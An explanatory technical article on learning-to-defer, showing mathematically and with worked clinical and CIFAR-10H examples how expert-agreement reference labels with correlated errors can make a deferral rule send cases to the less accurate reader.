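# Training deferral rules on expert-agreement labels instead of eventual outcomes

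## What a deferral rule learns from

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that divides decisions between a model and a person. A deferral rule, also called a rejector, sends each case to either the model or a human, and whichever receives it decides alone. This separation has a practical motive. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) note in *Who Should Predict?* that people who get a model's prediction as a second opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong, and that such pairings rarely do better than the human or the model alone.

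A clinic might have a model read some chest X-rays for pneumonia and a doctor read the rest. The clinic wants each scan to go to whichever reads that kind of scan better, so it needs a record of how often each was right on past scans. Ideally that record would be based on whether the patient had pneumonia, but the clinic's archive may hold no firm answer, only other doctors' opinions. A deferral rule trained on those opinions learns whether the model or the doctor is more likely to agree with them, which is often a good guide to which is right but sometimes a poor one.

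### The set-up and the ideal rule

Each training record is a triple (x, m, y), where x is the scan and anything else the model receives, m is the doctor's conclusion, and y is the reference label, meaning whatever the dataset treats as the correct answer. A lot of later work builds on the formulation in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which allows the human to know more than x. For example, a doctor may have read the patient's history or spoken to the patient. The record contains only the doctor's conclusion, so the rule has to learn to predict from x alone when the doctor tends to match y.

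The quantity to minimise is the system loss, which is the error rate of model and human taken together:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\right]$$

Here h is the model, r is the deferral rule, and r(x) = 1 means "defer". The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 past scans. The model decides 700 of them and differs from y on 35; the doctor decides the other 300 and differs from y on 30. The system loss is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%, and the coverage (the share of cases that the model decides itself) is 70%. The pair can have a lower loss than either the model or the doctor alone, because the loss excludes mistakes the doctor would make on the model's 700 scans and mistakes the model would make on the doctor's 300.

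The best possible rule follows from comparing two error rates on one kind of scan. If the model decides, it can do no better than name the most probable class, and it then errs with probability 1 − max P(y = k | x), where the maximum runs over the classes k. If the doctor decides, the error probability is 1 − P(m = y | x). The smaller error should win, so Mozannar and Sontag's ideal rule defers exactly when

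$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The rule defers to the human when the probability that the human matches y is at least the model's highest class probability. Suppose 80% of the scans similar to a given scan are labeled "pneumonia". If the doctor matches the label on 90% of such scans, the scan goes to the doctor, but if the doctor matches on only 70%, the model classifies it.

There is a less obvious consequence. A doctor who worked from x alone could never exceed the 80% in this example, because always giving the commonest answer is already the best use of x. To exceed it, the doctor's answer must be tied to y by something that x does not contain. The patient's history is one such tie. A habit of reading scans that the doctor shares with whoever supplied y is another, and the formula gives both the same credit. (With limited data or a weak model there is a further, more ordinary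 reason to defer, which is that the real model falls short of the best use of x.)

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Minimising the system loss directly is computationally hard, even when the model and the deferral rule are both linear and some linear pair makes no errors. Mozannar and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below one half in this case, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Builders therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that ordinary training methods can handle.

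Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate gives the classifier one extra output, which stands for "defer". Write p<sub>k</sub>(x) for the share of probability that the network puts on class k and p<sub>⊥</sub>(x) for the share it puts on deferring. The loss on one record is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\perp}(x)$$

When the doctor's conclusion differs from y, the second term is zero and the network trains as an ordinary classifier of y. When they match, putting probability on "defer" also lowers the loss. Over all scans that look alike, the average loss is lowest when p<sub>k</sub> = P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) and p<sub>⊥</sub> = P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). The denominators are equal, so choosing the largest output reproduces the ideal rule.

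Their consistency theorem guarantees that minimizing the surrogate produces the ideal rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. The model's flexibility matters in practice. Mozannar and colleagues generated artificial data on which a linear pair could reach zero error. A linear model trained with the 2020 surrogate got 89.1% of test cases right, compared with 97.9% for one trained with their own surrogate.

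The theorem applies to whichever y the builder supplied, because its proof starts from a joint distribution of x, m and y, and no step depends on where y came from. If the majority opinion of three doctors replaced every confirmed diagnosis in the clinic's records, the theorem would still hold, but the rule it leads to would be the ideal one for matching majority opinions. More data of this kind would bring the trained rule closer to that ideal but no closer to the ideal rule for diagnoses, and the two ideal rules may send some scans to different readers.

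Simpler methods depend on the label in the same way. Mozannar and colleagues recommend first trying a method that trains a classifier to predict y and a second model to predict whether the human matches y, then defers when the second model is more confident. Both approaches use the human's decision only to check whether it matches y. When human decisions are scarce, Mozannar and Sontag therefore train a small model to predict whether the human errs on cases without a recorded decision, so they don't need to predict the decision itself.

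Theorists have since strengthened the guarantee considerably. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, built surrogates that keep the 2020 property and also find a perfect pair within a restricted class of models whenever one exists. Their 2025 follow-up covers multiple experts, and systems in which the model is fixed and only the deferral rule is trained. Both papers allow general deferral costs, so a builder with outcome data could use it to set those costs. The usual cost, though, is still based on whether the expert's answer differs from the supplied label y. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes that consistency analyses generally assume that labels and costs are given, or can be acquired without a budget that affects the learning.

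### Four ways to make a reference label

The cheapest method is a majority vote that includes the annotator whose accuracy is being measured. Several people label each case, the majority label becomes y, and the builder randomly picks one of their answers to serve as m. The annotator's own vote therefore helps determine the y it is compared with. This self-inclusion raises the human's measured accuracy (the rate at which m matches y) whether or not the annotator knows anything.

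Taking y from an earlier annotation, made by different people from those who supply m, avoids that. The earlier annotation need not have been made for this purpose. Mozannar and Sontag tested simulated experts on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays whose training labels were extracted automatically from radiologists' written reports. Its validation labels, for 200 patients, are a consensus of three radiologists, so y means something different in training and validation.

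An adjudicated label is an agreement label that experts settle through discussion. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes how Google Health made such labels. Three radiologists reviewed every image in the final tuning and test sets and resolved their disagreements by discussing them anonymously online, so that seniority and personality would carry less weight. Four other radiologists then read the images independently, and the team scored both their readings and the models' against the panel's labels. The panel often ended up recording difficult findings that only one radiologist saw at first, which a majority vote would have left out.

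*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared individual readers, majority votes and panel discussion on 1,100 chest X-rays. Six radiologists reviewed each X-ray for six findings, and the methods were judged on agreement between observers and the reproducibility of the label. Both are sensible criteria for a reference standard, but they cannot reveal a shared error, because radiologists who all misread a shadow in the same way will agree perfectly and produce a perfectly reproducible label.

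An outcome label records a later event or measurement, such as a loan default, a new arrest, or a biopsy result. It does not depend on what anyone thought when looking at the case. It may still be an incomplete measure of what the decision-maker cares about. For example, arrest records miss crimes that never lead to an arrest.

### Several kinds of label in one benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues assembled the widest comparison of deferral methods of its time, and it mixes these designs. Besides artificial data, it includes five datasets with real human decisions, each of which they mark in one of two ways. "Random annotator" means that several people annotated each case, the target is their consensus, and the human decision is one of their annotations, drawn at random. "Separate human annotation" means that the human decision is completely separate from the annotations behind the target.

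| Dataset | Cases | Mark in the benchmark | What y is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10,000 | Separate human annotation | The label in the original image collection |
| ImageNet-16H (photographs with added noise, 16 classes) | 1,200 | Separate human annotation | A label made apart from the human readings |
| Hate speech (tweets, 3 classes) | 25,000 | Random annotator | The consensus of the tweet's annotators |
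| COMPAS (criminal defendants, 2 classes) | 1,000 | Separate human annotation | Rearrest within two years |
| NIH chest X-rays (4 findings, each present or absent) | 4,000 | Random annotator | A consensus of radiologists |

Two marks are too few to distinguish the kinds of label. On the tweets, "random annotator" describes self-inclusion. The chest X-ray row has the same mark, but it draws on the Google Health study, in which the panel and the readers were separate. To explain their notation, Mozannar and colleagues also use a chest X-ray example, in which y could be a consensus of three or more radiologists and the human a single radiologist "not involved with the label". If the benchmark follows that description, the row has an adjudicated label without self-inclusion.

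In the COMPAS row, y is an outcome label, although the heading suggests that a second team of annotators produced it. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) collected the dataset's human predictions to compare people with COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to assess risk. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), which repeated the experiment, describes the procedure. Four hundred people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right, according to the record of arrests.

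The benchmark's results table reports each method's accuracy on each dataset, and the best method reaches 96.9% on CIFAR-10H and 68.2% on COMPAS. Most of that gap probably reflects the tasks, since naming the object in a photograph is easier than predicting from a few facts what someone will do over two years. But the two figures also measure different things, because accuracy on CIFAR-10H is the rate of agreement with earlier annotators, while accuracy on COMPAS is the rate of agreement with what actually happened.

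### Why builders use agreement labels

The first reason to use expert-agreement labels is cost. Unlike ordinary classification, deferral needs a human decision as well as a reference label for every record, and Mozannar and colleagues cite the expense of this data as a reason to prefer small, simple models. A single round of annotation with several people per case supplies both. One person's answer becomes the human decision m, and the consensus becomes the reference label y. Public datasets with multiple annotations already exist, and builders still reuse them. For example, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sorts the CIFAR-10H annotations into three groups and treats each group as an expert whose answers are drawn at random.

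Better agreement labels take more expert work, so there are fewer of them. In the Google Health study, software that read radiology reports labelled over 560,000 training images, radiologists reviewed about 37,000 images themselves, and the panel verdicts released for the public NIH collection cover 4,374. But a panel can label an X-ray as soon as it is taken, while a label for rearrest within two years takes two years to complete. Lin and colleagues point out that in most justice settings, the people who make predictions either cannot observe the outcome immediately or never observe it.

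Waiting does not always help, because some outcomes can occur only if an earlier decision allowed them. As *Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (2022) notes, a defendant can be rearrested only if the court grants bail, and a borrower can fail to repay only if the lender grants the loan. Past decisions therefore determine which cases have outcomes, and the paper argues that learning to defer has no method for learning from such partial, non-random data. Research has begun to relax the assumption that records are complete and prompt. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), for instance, the system learns accuracies from human feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. Agreement labels avoid the problem because a builder can show three loan officers any applicant's file, including a refused applicant's, and so obtain a value of y for every case in the archive.

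## How an agreement label moves cases between human and model

The panel of doctors that supplies y is sometimes wrong. If the clinic later obtained CT scans that settled whether each patient had pneumonia, it could count the mistakes made by the doctor, the model and the panel. The panel's error rate matters for the deferral rule, but it matters more whether the doctor or the model makes the same mistakes as the panel.

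### The agreement identity

Suppose a group of similar scans has two possible answers, "pneumonia" and "clear". Let p, m and q be the true accuracy of the doctor, the model and the panel label in this group, meaning how often each matches the CT result. Here m no longer stands for the doctor's conclusion, as it did above.

With two answers, the doctor and the panel agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors were independent, these events would have probabilities pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). If the errors overlap, both probabilities rise by the same amount, c<sub>H</sub>, which is the covariance between the doctor's being right and the panel's being right. (The amounts are equal because p and q are fixed, so each extra scan that both get right leaves one more that both get wrong.) The measured accuracies are therefore

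$$A_H = pq+(1-p)(1-q)+2c_H$$

$$A_M = mq+(1-m)(1-q)+2c_M$$

The covariance is the share of scans on which the two err together, minus the share expected by chance. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines error correlation between classifiers in the same way, separately for each true class.

If a doctor and a panel are each right on 80% of scans and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of scans, so measuring the doctor against the panel understates the doctor's accuracy by 12 points. If both are wrong on 10% of scans rather than the 4% expected by chance, c<sub>H</sub> is 0.06 and the measured accuracy equals the true 80%. If both are wrong on more than 10%, the measured accuracy is too high.

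This ambiguity also arises in evaluating diagnostic tests. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed that positively dependent errors in a test and its reference can bias the test's apparent accuracy in either direction. In one of its examples, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) of 0.8. With moderate dependence, the test's apparent sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, an error correlation of 0.4 with the reference raises a test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%.

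### From two accuracies to one gap

A deferral rule only needs to know which of the two accuracies is higher, and by how much. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

$$A_H-A_M=(p-m)(2q-1)+2(c_H-c_M)$$

The true gap, p − m, is multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a coin toss. The other term depends only on the difference between the covariances, so equal amounts of overlap for the doctor and the model cancel out.

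On every scan the panel gets wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake and a mistake counts as correct. The measured gap therefore differs from the true one by at most 2(1 − q). If the labels are right 98% of the time, any true gap above 0.04 keeps its sign whatever the overlap. If they are right 75% of the time, the bound is 0.5, which is too loose to be of much use.

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, reached a matching result by simulation. They compared two tests against one imperfect reference and found that the bias in the differences in sensitivity and specificity was often fairly small. Strong bias occurred only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. When they compared the tests by odds ratios, the bias was larger and appeared even with uncorrelated errors.

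### Independent errors shrink the gap

If the panel's errors are unrelated to the doctor's and the model's, both covariances are zero and the measured gap equals the true gap times 2q − 1. When q is above 0.5, the two gaps have the same sign, so a rule that picks the more accurate reader still picks correctly.

Much of the literature on noisy labels is encouraging for this reason. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) relates accuracy on noisy labels to true accuracy when the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. According to *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), if every label has the same chance of being flipped, below one half, a classifier that converges on the best prediction of the noisy labels also converges on the best prediction of the true ones. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels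 in supervised classification* (2021) finds that several sets of noisy manual labels can even train a better classifier than one set of true labels, but its model leaves out correlated labelling errors, which it lists as future work.

Otherwise harmless label noise can change who handles a case once the rule includes a penalty for consulting the expert. Mozannar and Sontag allow such a penalty, and the rule then defers only where the human's advantage is at least as large. Suppose a clinic sets the penalty at 0.07, so the rule sends scans to a doctor only where the doctor would prevent at least seven errors per hundred. In one group of scans, the doctor's true advantage is 0.10, so those scans should go to the doctor. With panel labels that are right 80% of the time, the measured advantage is only 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the scans stay with the model.

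The same happens in every group where the true advantage lies between 0.07 and about 0.117. The mistake always leads to too little deferral and too much coverage. A builder who knows q can correct it by reducing the charge as well, here to 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.042, but only if the errors are independent.

### Shared errors can reverse it

If the doctor is truly better, the measured gap changes sign once c<sub>M</sub> exceeds c<sub>H</sub> by more than (p − m)(2q − 1)/2. For a true gap of 0.10 and labels that are right 80% of the time, that threshold is 0.03, so three extra shared errors per hundred scans cancel a ten-point advantage. The same threshold applies with the roles reversed when the model is better.

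**A shared blind spot.** A clinic buys a model whose developer trained it on CT-confirmed cases, then trains only the deferral rule on its own archive of panel labels. In one group of scans the heart hides part of the lung, and the clinic's doctors, who learned from one another, tend to miss the same pneumonias there. The doctor is right on 70% of these scans, the model on 80% and the panel on 72%. The covariance with the panel is 0.15 for the doctor and 0.02 for the model, so

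$$A_H=0.504+0.084+0.300=0.888$$

$$A_M=0.576+0.056+0.040=0.672$$

The doctor is ten points less accurate than the model on these scans but appears almost 22 points more accurate when judged by the agreement label. The rule therefore sends the scans to the doctor, so the clinic makes 300 errors per thousand instead of 200.

**A dissenting specialist.** Here the clinic trains the model itself, on panel labels. In another group, a specialist recognises a faint pattern that most of the panel reads as clear lung. The specialist is right on 85% of these scans, the model on 74% and the panel on 75%. The specialist's covariance with the panel is only 0.02, while the model's is 0.165:

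$$A_H=0.6375+0.0375+0.040=0.715$$

$$A_M=0.555+0.065+0.330=0.950$$

The rule keeps the scans with the model, which results in 110 extra errors per thousand scans. Many of the errors the archive attributes to the specialist are cases where the specialist was right and the panel was wrong.

The counts below assume 2,000 scans in each group.

| | Blind spot: doctor | Blind spot: model | Specialist case: doctor | Specialist case: model |
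|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, label right | 1,308 | 1,192 | 1,315 | 1,440 |
| Wrong, label wrong (counts as correct) | 468 | 152 | 115 | 460 |
| Right, label wrong (counts as a mistake) | 92 | 408 | 385 | 40 |
| Wrong, label right | 132 | 248 | 185 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| Measured accuracy | 88.8% | 67.2% | 71.5% | 95.0% |

### Where the shared errors come from

Doctors and panels can share errors because they had the same training or follow the same guidelines. Self-inclusion is a special case of this overlap. A more basic source of shared error is the image itself. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of models that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image the model received. If a lesion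 does not show on the image, the reader and the model both miss it, even if the reader never sees the model's output.

Their review includes a suggestive pair of results for one commercial family of models. The software's sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays. It was 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read blind, and clinicians reached 65.3% against those scans. The two evaluations also differed in size, design and patients, so the drop cannot be attributed to the reference label alone. But a builder could have learned only from the second evaluation that the clinicians were finding more disease than the software.

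Training on agreement labels also pushes a model toward the panel's consistent errors, because those errors are part of what it learns to predict. Suppose a certain faint shadow is pneumonia, but the panel nearly always calls it "clear." The model's training loss is lowest when it calls the shadow "clear" too. The model doesn't learn the panel's random errors, because nothing in the scan predicts them and they average out in training.

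In the extreme case, the scan fully determines what the panel will conclude, and the model has enough data to learn the pattern. The model is then right exactly when the panel is right, so m equals q and c<sub>M</sub> equals q(1 − q). At q = 0.75 that is 0.1875, and the model in the specialist example is already close to it at 0.165. More training data would raise that model's measured accuracy from 95% towards 100% but its true accuracy only from 74% towards 75%. The specialist's measured accuracy would stay at 71.5%, so the rule would still wrongly choose the model, by a wider margin than before.

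Alkhattab and Bokhary cite evidence that texture measurements from dental X-rays can identify diseased regions that human readers had called clear. They point out that training a model to reproduce the readers' labels teaches it to ignore this information.

### Evidence from language models

A direct test needs a decision, a reference label and the true answer for each case. Researchers who use one language model to grade others often have all three, because many test questions come with known answers.

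Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and used one model as the judge, with its answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. Both worked examples above follow this pattern, with the panel as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84), even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

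Models can share errors without having learned from each other's labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies choose the better of two responses. The models were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

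Correlated errors could lead a deferral rule to favor the model over a human who is never wrong. Suppose one of these models supplied the labels, another were the model in the deferral system, and both were right 92% of the time. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors is then a covariance of about 0.041. By the identity, the model would match the labels on about 93.5% of cases, while a human who was never wrong would match them on 92%. Getting the labels from another company's model would probably not help, since Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. The correlation was much lower, 0.07, for pairs of a leading model and a weaker open-weight one.

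*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a real case in which judges reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points. Two judge models scored Gemma lower than Qwen, by 12.7 and 11.5 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. These judges graded finished answers rather than supplying their own labels, and the paper does not attribute the difference to shared mistakes. But the arithmetic is the same, because a reference that treats two decision-makers' errors differently can reverse their ranking.

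### Why more data or a better loss does not help

More data or a better surrogate loss only helps the rule match the panel, and in the blind-spot group the worse reader scores 0.216 higher against the panel's labels. Mozannar and Sontag's loss has an adjustable weight, α, on training cases where the expert matches the label, which encourages or discourages deferral. Adjusting α does not help either, because an error shared by the expert and the panel still counts as a match.

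Correcting for the label's overall error rate can make things worse. If the panel is right 72% of the time, a builder might divide the measured gap by 2q − 1, as the independent case suggests. In the blind-spot group, this turns a gap of 0.216 into 0.49. When Fiedler applied one correction to both models, errors of 12.7 and 11.5 points in the wrong direction grew to 33.0 and 21.8. Only a method that used known answers for each model separately recovered the right sign with any confidence, and it overshot the true difference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several standard corrections on simulated data with dependent errors, and all performed poorly.

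The clinic cannot tell from the agreement rates alone which situation it is in. The rates of 88.8% and 67.2% in the blind-spot example would also arise if the panel were right 95% of the time, all errors were independent, and the doctor and the model were right on about 93% and 69% of scans. Deferral would then be the correct choice. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* proposes a partial check that estimates accuracies from each set of three classifiers and looks for contradictions, but it requires at least four classifiers. The usual deferral record contains one human decision, one model prediction and one label, so there is only one set of three and nothing to compare it with. The clinic therefore needs at least a few outcomes to tell the two situations apart.

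### More than two classes, and more than one group

The identity assumes two classes. With more, two readers can both be wrong and still disagree, so agreement becomes

$$A_H=pq+c_H+s\,\left[(1-p)(1-q)+c_H\right]$$

where s is the share of joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer. Independent guessing among the wrong answers would make s small, but Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both erred, on questions where chance would give 33%. If s were 0.6 for both readers in the blind-spot example, the doctor's measured accuracy would be 79.4% and the model's 64.2%. The gap is smaller but still has the wrong sign.

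The accuracies and covariances must also come from one group of similar cases. Pooling easy and hard scans creates covariance even when errors are independent within each group. If the doctor and the panel are each right on 95% of easy scans and 65% of hard ones, pooling equal numbers of each gives a covariance of 0.0225. This does no harm if the model finds the same scans hard, because the two covariances then cancel. But difficulty probably doesn't fully explain shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using weaker models' errors to measure it, the average correlation among the leading models changed little, from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

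Pooled figures can also hide reversals within the groups. Suppose half the clinic's scans belong to the blind-spot group and half to the specialist group. Overall, the doctors' measured accuracy is 80.2% and the models' is 81.1%, while the true figures are 77.5% and 77%. These gaps look small, but the trained rule sends every scan to the worse reader. The resulting system is right 72% of the time, less often than the doctors or the models alone. Sending every scan to the better reader would raise accuracy to 82.5%.

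Testing the system on held-out scans with panel labels would not expose the problem, because its measured accuracy would be 91.9%. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes a similar problem in fairness research, where a substitute label relates differently to the real target in different groups of people, and evaluating a model on that label hides the harm. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported that researchers had paid less attention to faulty test labels than to faulty training labels.

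## CIFAR-10H: crowd workers scored against an earlier annotation

Photographs of everyday objects are about the most favourable case for an agreement label, because most people can tell a horse from a truck and each photograph has a correct answer. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of such photographs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is only 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-10H adds crowd workers' answers for the test images, and deferral researchers have used these as human decisions since 2020.

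### Two rounds of human labels

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.50 to sort 200 images, which took about 15 minutes. They showed an obvious image after every 20 trials to check that the workers were paying attention. Fourteen workers scored below 75% on these checks, and dropping them leaves 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. The researchers wanted to train classifiers on the full spread of human answers, not to study deferral, and they chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about small, blurry pictures than about sharp ones.

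The main deferral experiments on CIFAR-10H score each worker against the original CIFAR-10 label, not against the other 50 votes on the image. They use that label as y and the votes only to supply the human decision m, so a worker's vote has no influence on the label it is scored against. But y is still a human annotation. As Peterson and colleagues note, the "true" category in benchmarks like this one comes from human consensus or from the database's creators.

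Some of the original labels are probably wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and found an average error rate of at least 3.3%. Individual test sets can differ a lot from that average, and CIFAR-10's labels may well be cleaner. Workers match the original label about 95% of the time, and most of them would reject a plainly wrong label, so plainly wrong labels can make up at most roughly 5% of the test set. The true share must be well below that, because some of the mismatches are the workers' own mistakes.

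### The 2020 experiment

Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H to test whether a deferral rule can learn from a limited number of human decisions. They treated the 50,000 training images as cases without a recorded human decision. They randomly split the 10,000 annotated images into equal training and test sets, and repeated the split ten times.

The experiment simulates a human by drawing one answer for each image from the vote counts, so if 46 of 51 workers chose "cat", the simulated human answers "cat" with probability 46/51. On average, the simulated human matches the original label on 95.22% of images, but the rate is 91.0% for cats and 97.8% for horses, and a deferral rule can learn from this variation. The simulation preserves how hard each image is for people but loses the habits of individual workers, because each answer may come from a different worker.

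The experiment compared three methods. The first predicts which of the 50,000 unannotated images the human would get wrong, then trains on all the data together. The second is a two-step version that trains on those images first, then learns to defer from the annotated half. The third compares the confidence of two separately trained models. In the table, the human's accuracy on deferred images follows arithmetically from the other three figures.

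| Method | Coverage | Model, on images it keeps | Human, on deferred images | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human errors | 51.67% | 99.2% | about 93% | 96.29% |
| Two-step | 60.81% | 98.11% | about 93% | 96.03% |
| Separate confidence scores | 79.48% | 96.09% | about 91% | 95.09% |

The best method beats the human alone by about one point, and the confidence method does no better than sending every image to the human. The human also matches the label less often on deferred images than overall, as expected if the rule leaves the easy images to the model. The best system misses 3.7 labels per hundred, and the model accounts for only about 0.4 of these. On the other 3.3, a crowd worker disagrees with the original label. Nearly nine in ten of the system's counted errors are therefore disagreements between two human readings, which affects how far to trust the result.

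### When the human carries the score

When the human's measured accuracy is high, a model that has learned nothing can go unnoticed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) compares six training losses for systems that can defer to any of 5, 10 or 20 workers from CIFAR-10H. All six start from the same frozen image network. The results below are averages over five random draws of 20 workers. "Model alone" means the model's accuracy on every test image, including those it would defer.

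| Training loss | Coverage | Model alone | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreuil and colleagues | 53.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| One-vs-all | 33.5% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Rewarding one correct expert per case | 39.9% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Mozannar and Sontag, extended to several experts | 18.3% | 74.2% | 95.1% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.2% | 47.0% | 94.9% |
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | 0.0% | 4.5% | 94.8% |
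| No deferral | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

The asymmetric softmax and the 2025 loss from Mao and colleagues defer at least 99% of the images. The Mao loss produced a model that picks the right class 4.5% of the time, less than half as often as random guessing, yet the system's score is still within 1.3 points of the best. Judged by the last column alone, the method looks only slightly weaker than the others. Coverage and the model's own accuracy reveal the failure, so deferral papers should report both.

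The human answers in this experiment are mostly imputed. Each worker labelled 200 of the 10,000 images, so about 98% of the answers are missing, and Montreuil and colleagues fill the gaps with predictions from a smoothed class prior. If this prior is the overall frequency of each class, its predictions would be right about one time in ten, since the ten classes are equally common. A human accuracy of 95% is hard to explain unless the imputation also uses each image's own class. If it does, the human's score is partly the result of comparing the label with itself.

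### Weakening the human on purpose

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses the same data but makes the humans much less accurate. Injected noise leaves each of its three experts (groups of annotators) reliable on only four of the ten classes, and their accuracies fall to between 43.2% and 44.5%. Someone who is right 95% of the time on four classes and guesses on the other six would score about the same (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44). The model's task is also harder, because its images have added Gaussian noise.

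The learned system is right on 65.2% of images, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that picks an expert at random whenever the model's confidence is below 0.5. The system defers about 95% of the images, and the experts are right on 58% to 80% of those they receive. This is well above their average accuracy, so the system has evidently learned which experts are better at which images.

This is a reasonable test of routing, but it has little bearing on the reference label. The injected errors don't depend on whether the original label is right, so they don't create the shared errors that could reverse the measured gap between human and model. The experts also differ so widely from class to class that a few wrong labels could hardly hide which of them is better.

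### Workers who tire

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined the raw data, which record each worker's 200 answers in order. They found an average accuracy of 94.9%, slightly below the 2020 figure, probably because they included the 14 workers who had failed the attention checks. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first hundred images and the second. Nine of the 18 had passed the checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so a run of hard images does not explain the decline. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate.

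An ordinary deferral rule treats such a worker as equally reliable throughout. Mou and colleagues built one rule with a separate deferral output for each of 50 time steps, and another that also uses whether the worker's recent answers were correct. They chose three workers whose accuracy drifted markedly and simulated humans with the same accuracy curves. System accuracy for the three was 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% with the ordinary rule, and about 93.8%, 93.6% and 94.9% with the time-aware rules.

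The simulated humans' probability of being right depends only on the time step, not on the image. Mou and colleagues therefore also replayed the workers' actual answers. The version with feedback gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the ordinary rule, although 200 answers per worker are too few to distinguish the smallest gain from zero.

An agreement label can measure this kind of human error well. A worker whose attention lapses makes mistakes that have little to do with whatever misled the original annotator, so the two sets of errors should be close to independent. The label then understates how much better the alert worker is than the tired one, but it still ranks them correctly. However, the 18 workers who drifted this much are only 0.7% of the total, and the experiment used the three whose decline had the clearest pattern.

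### What a one-point difference is worth

In CIFAR-10H, the gap between agreement and truth is probably small on average. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the original labels with the CIFAR-10H votes and gave each test image an uncertainty score. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, which suggests that the original labels mostly capture what people see. The original annotators and the crowd workers can still make the same mistake, such as when a blurred deer looks like a horse to everyone, but this should be uncommon because most of the photographs show their subject clearly.

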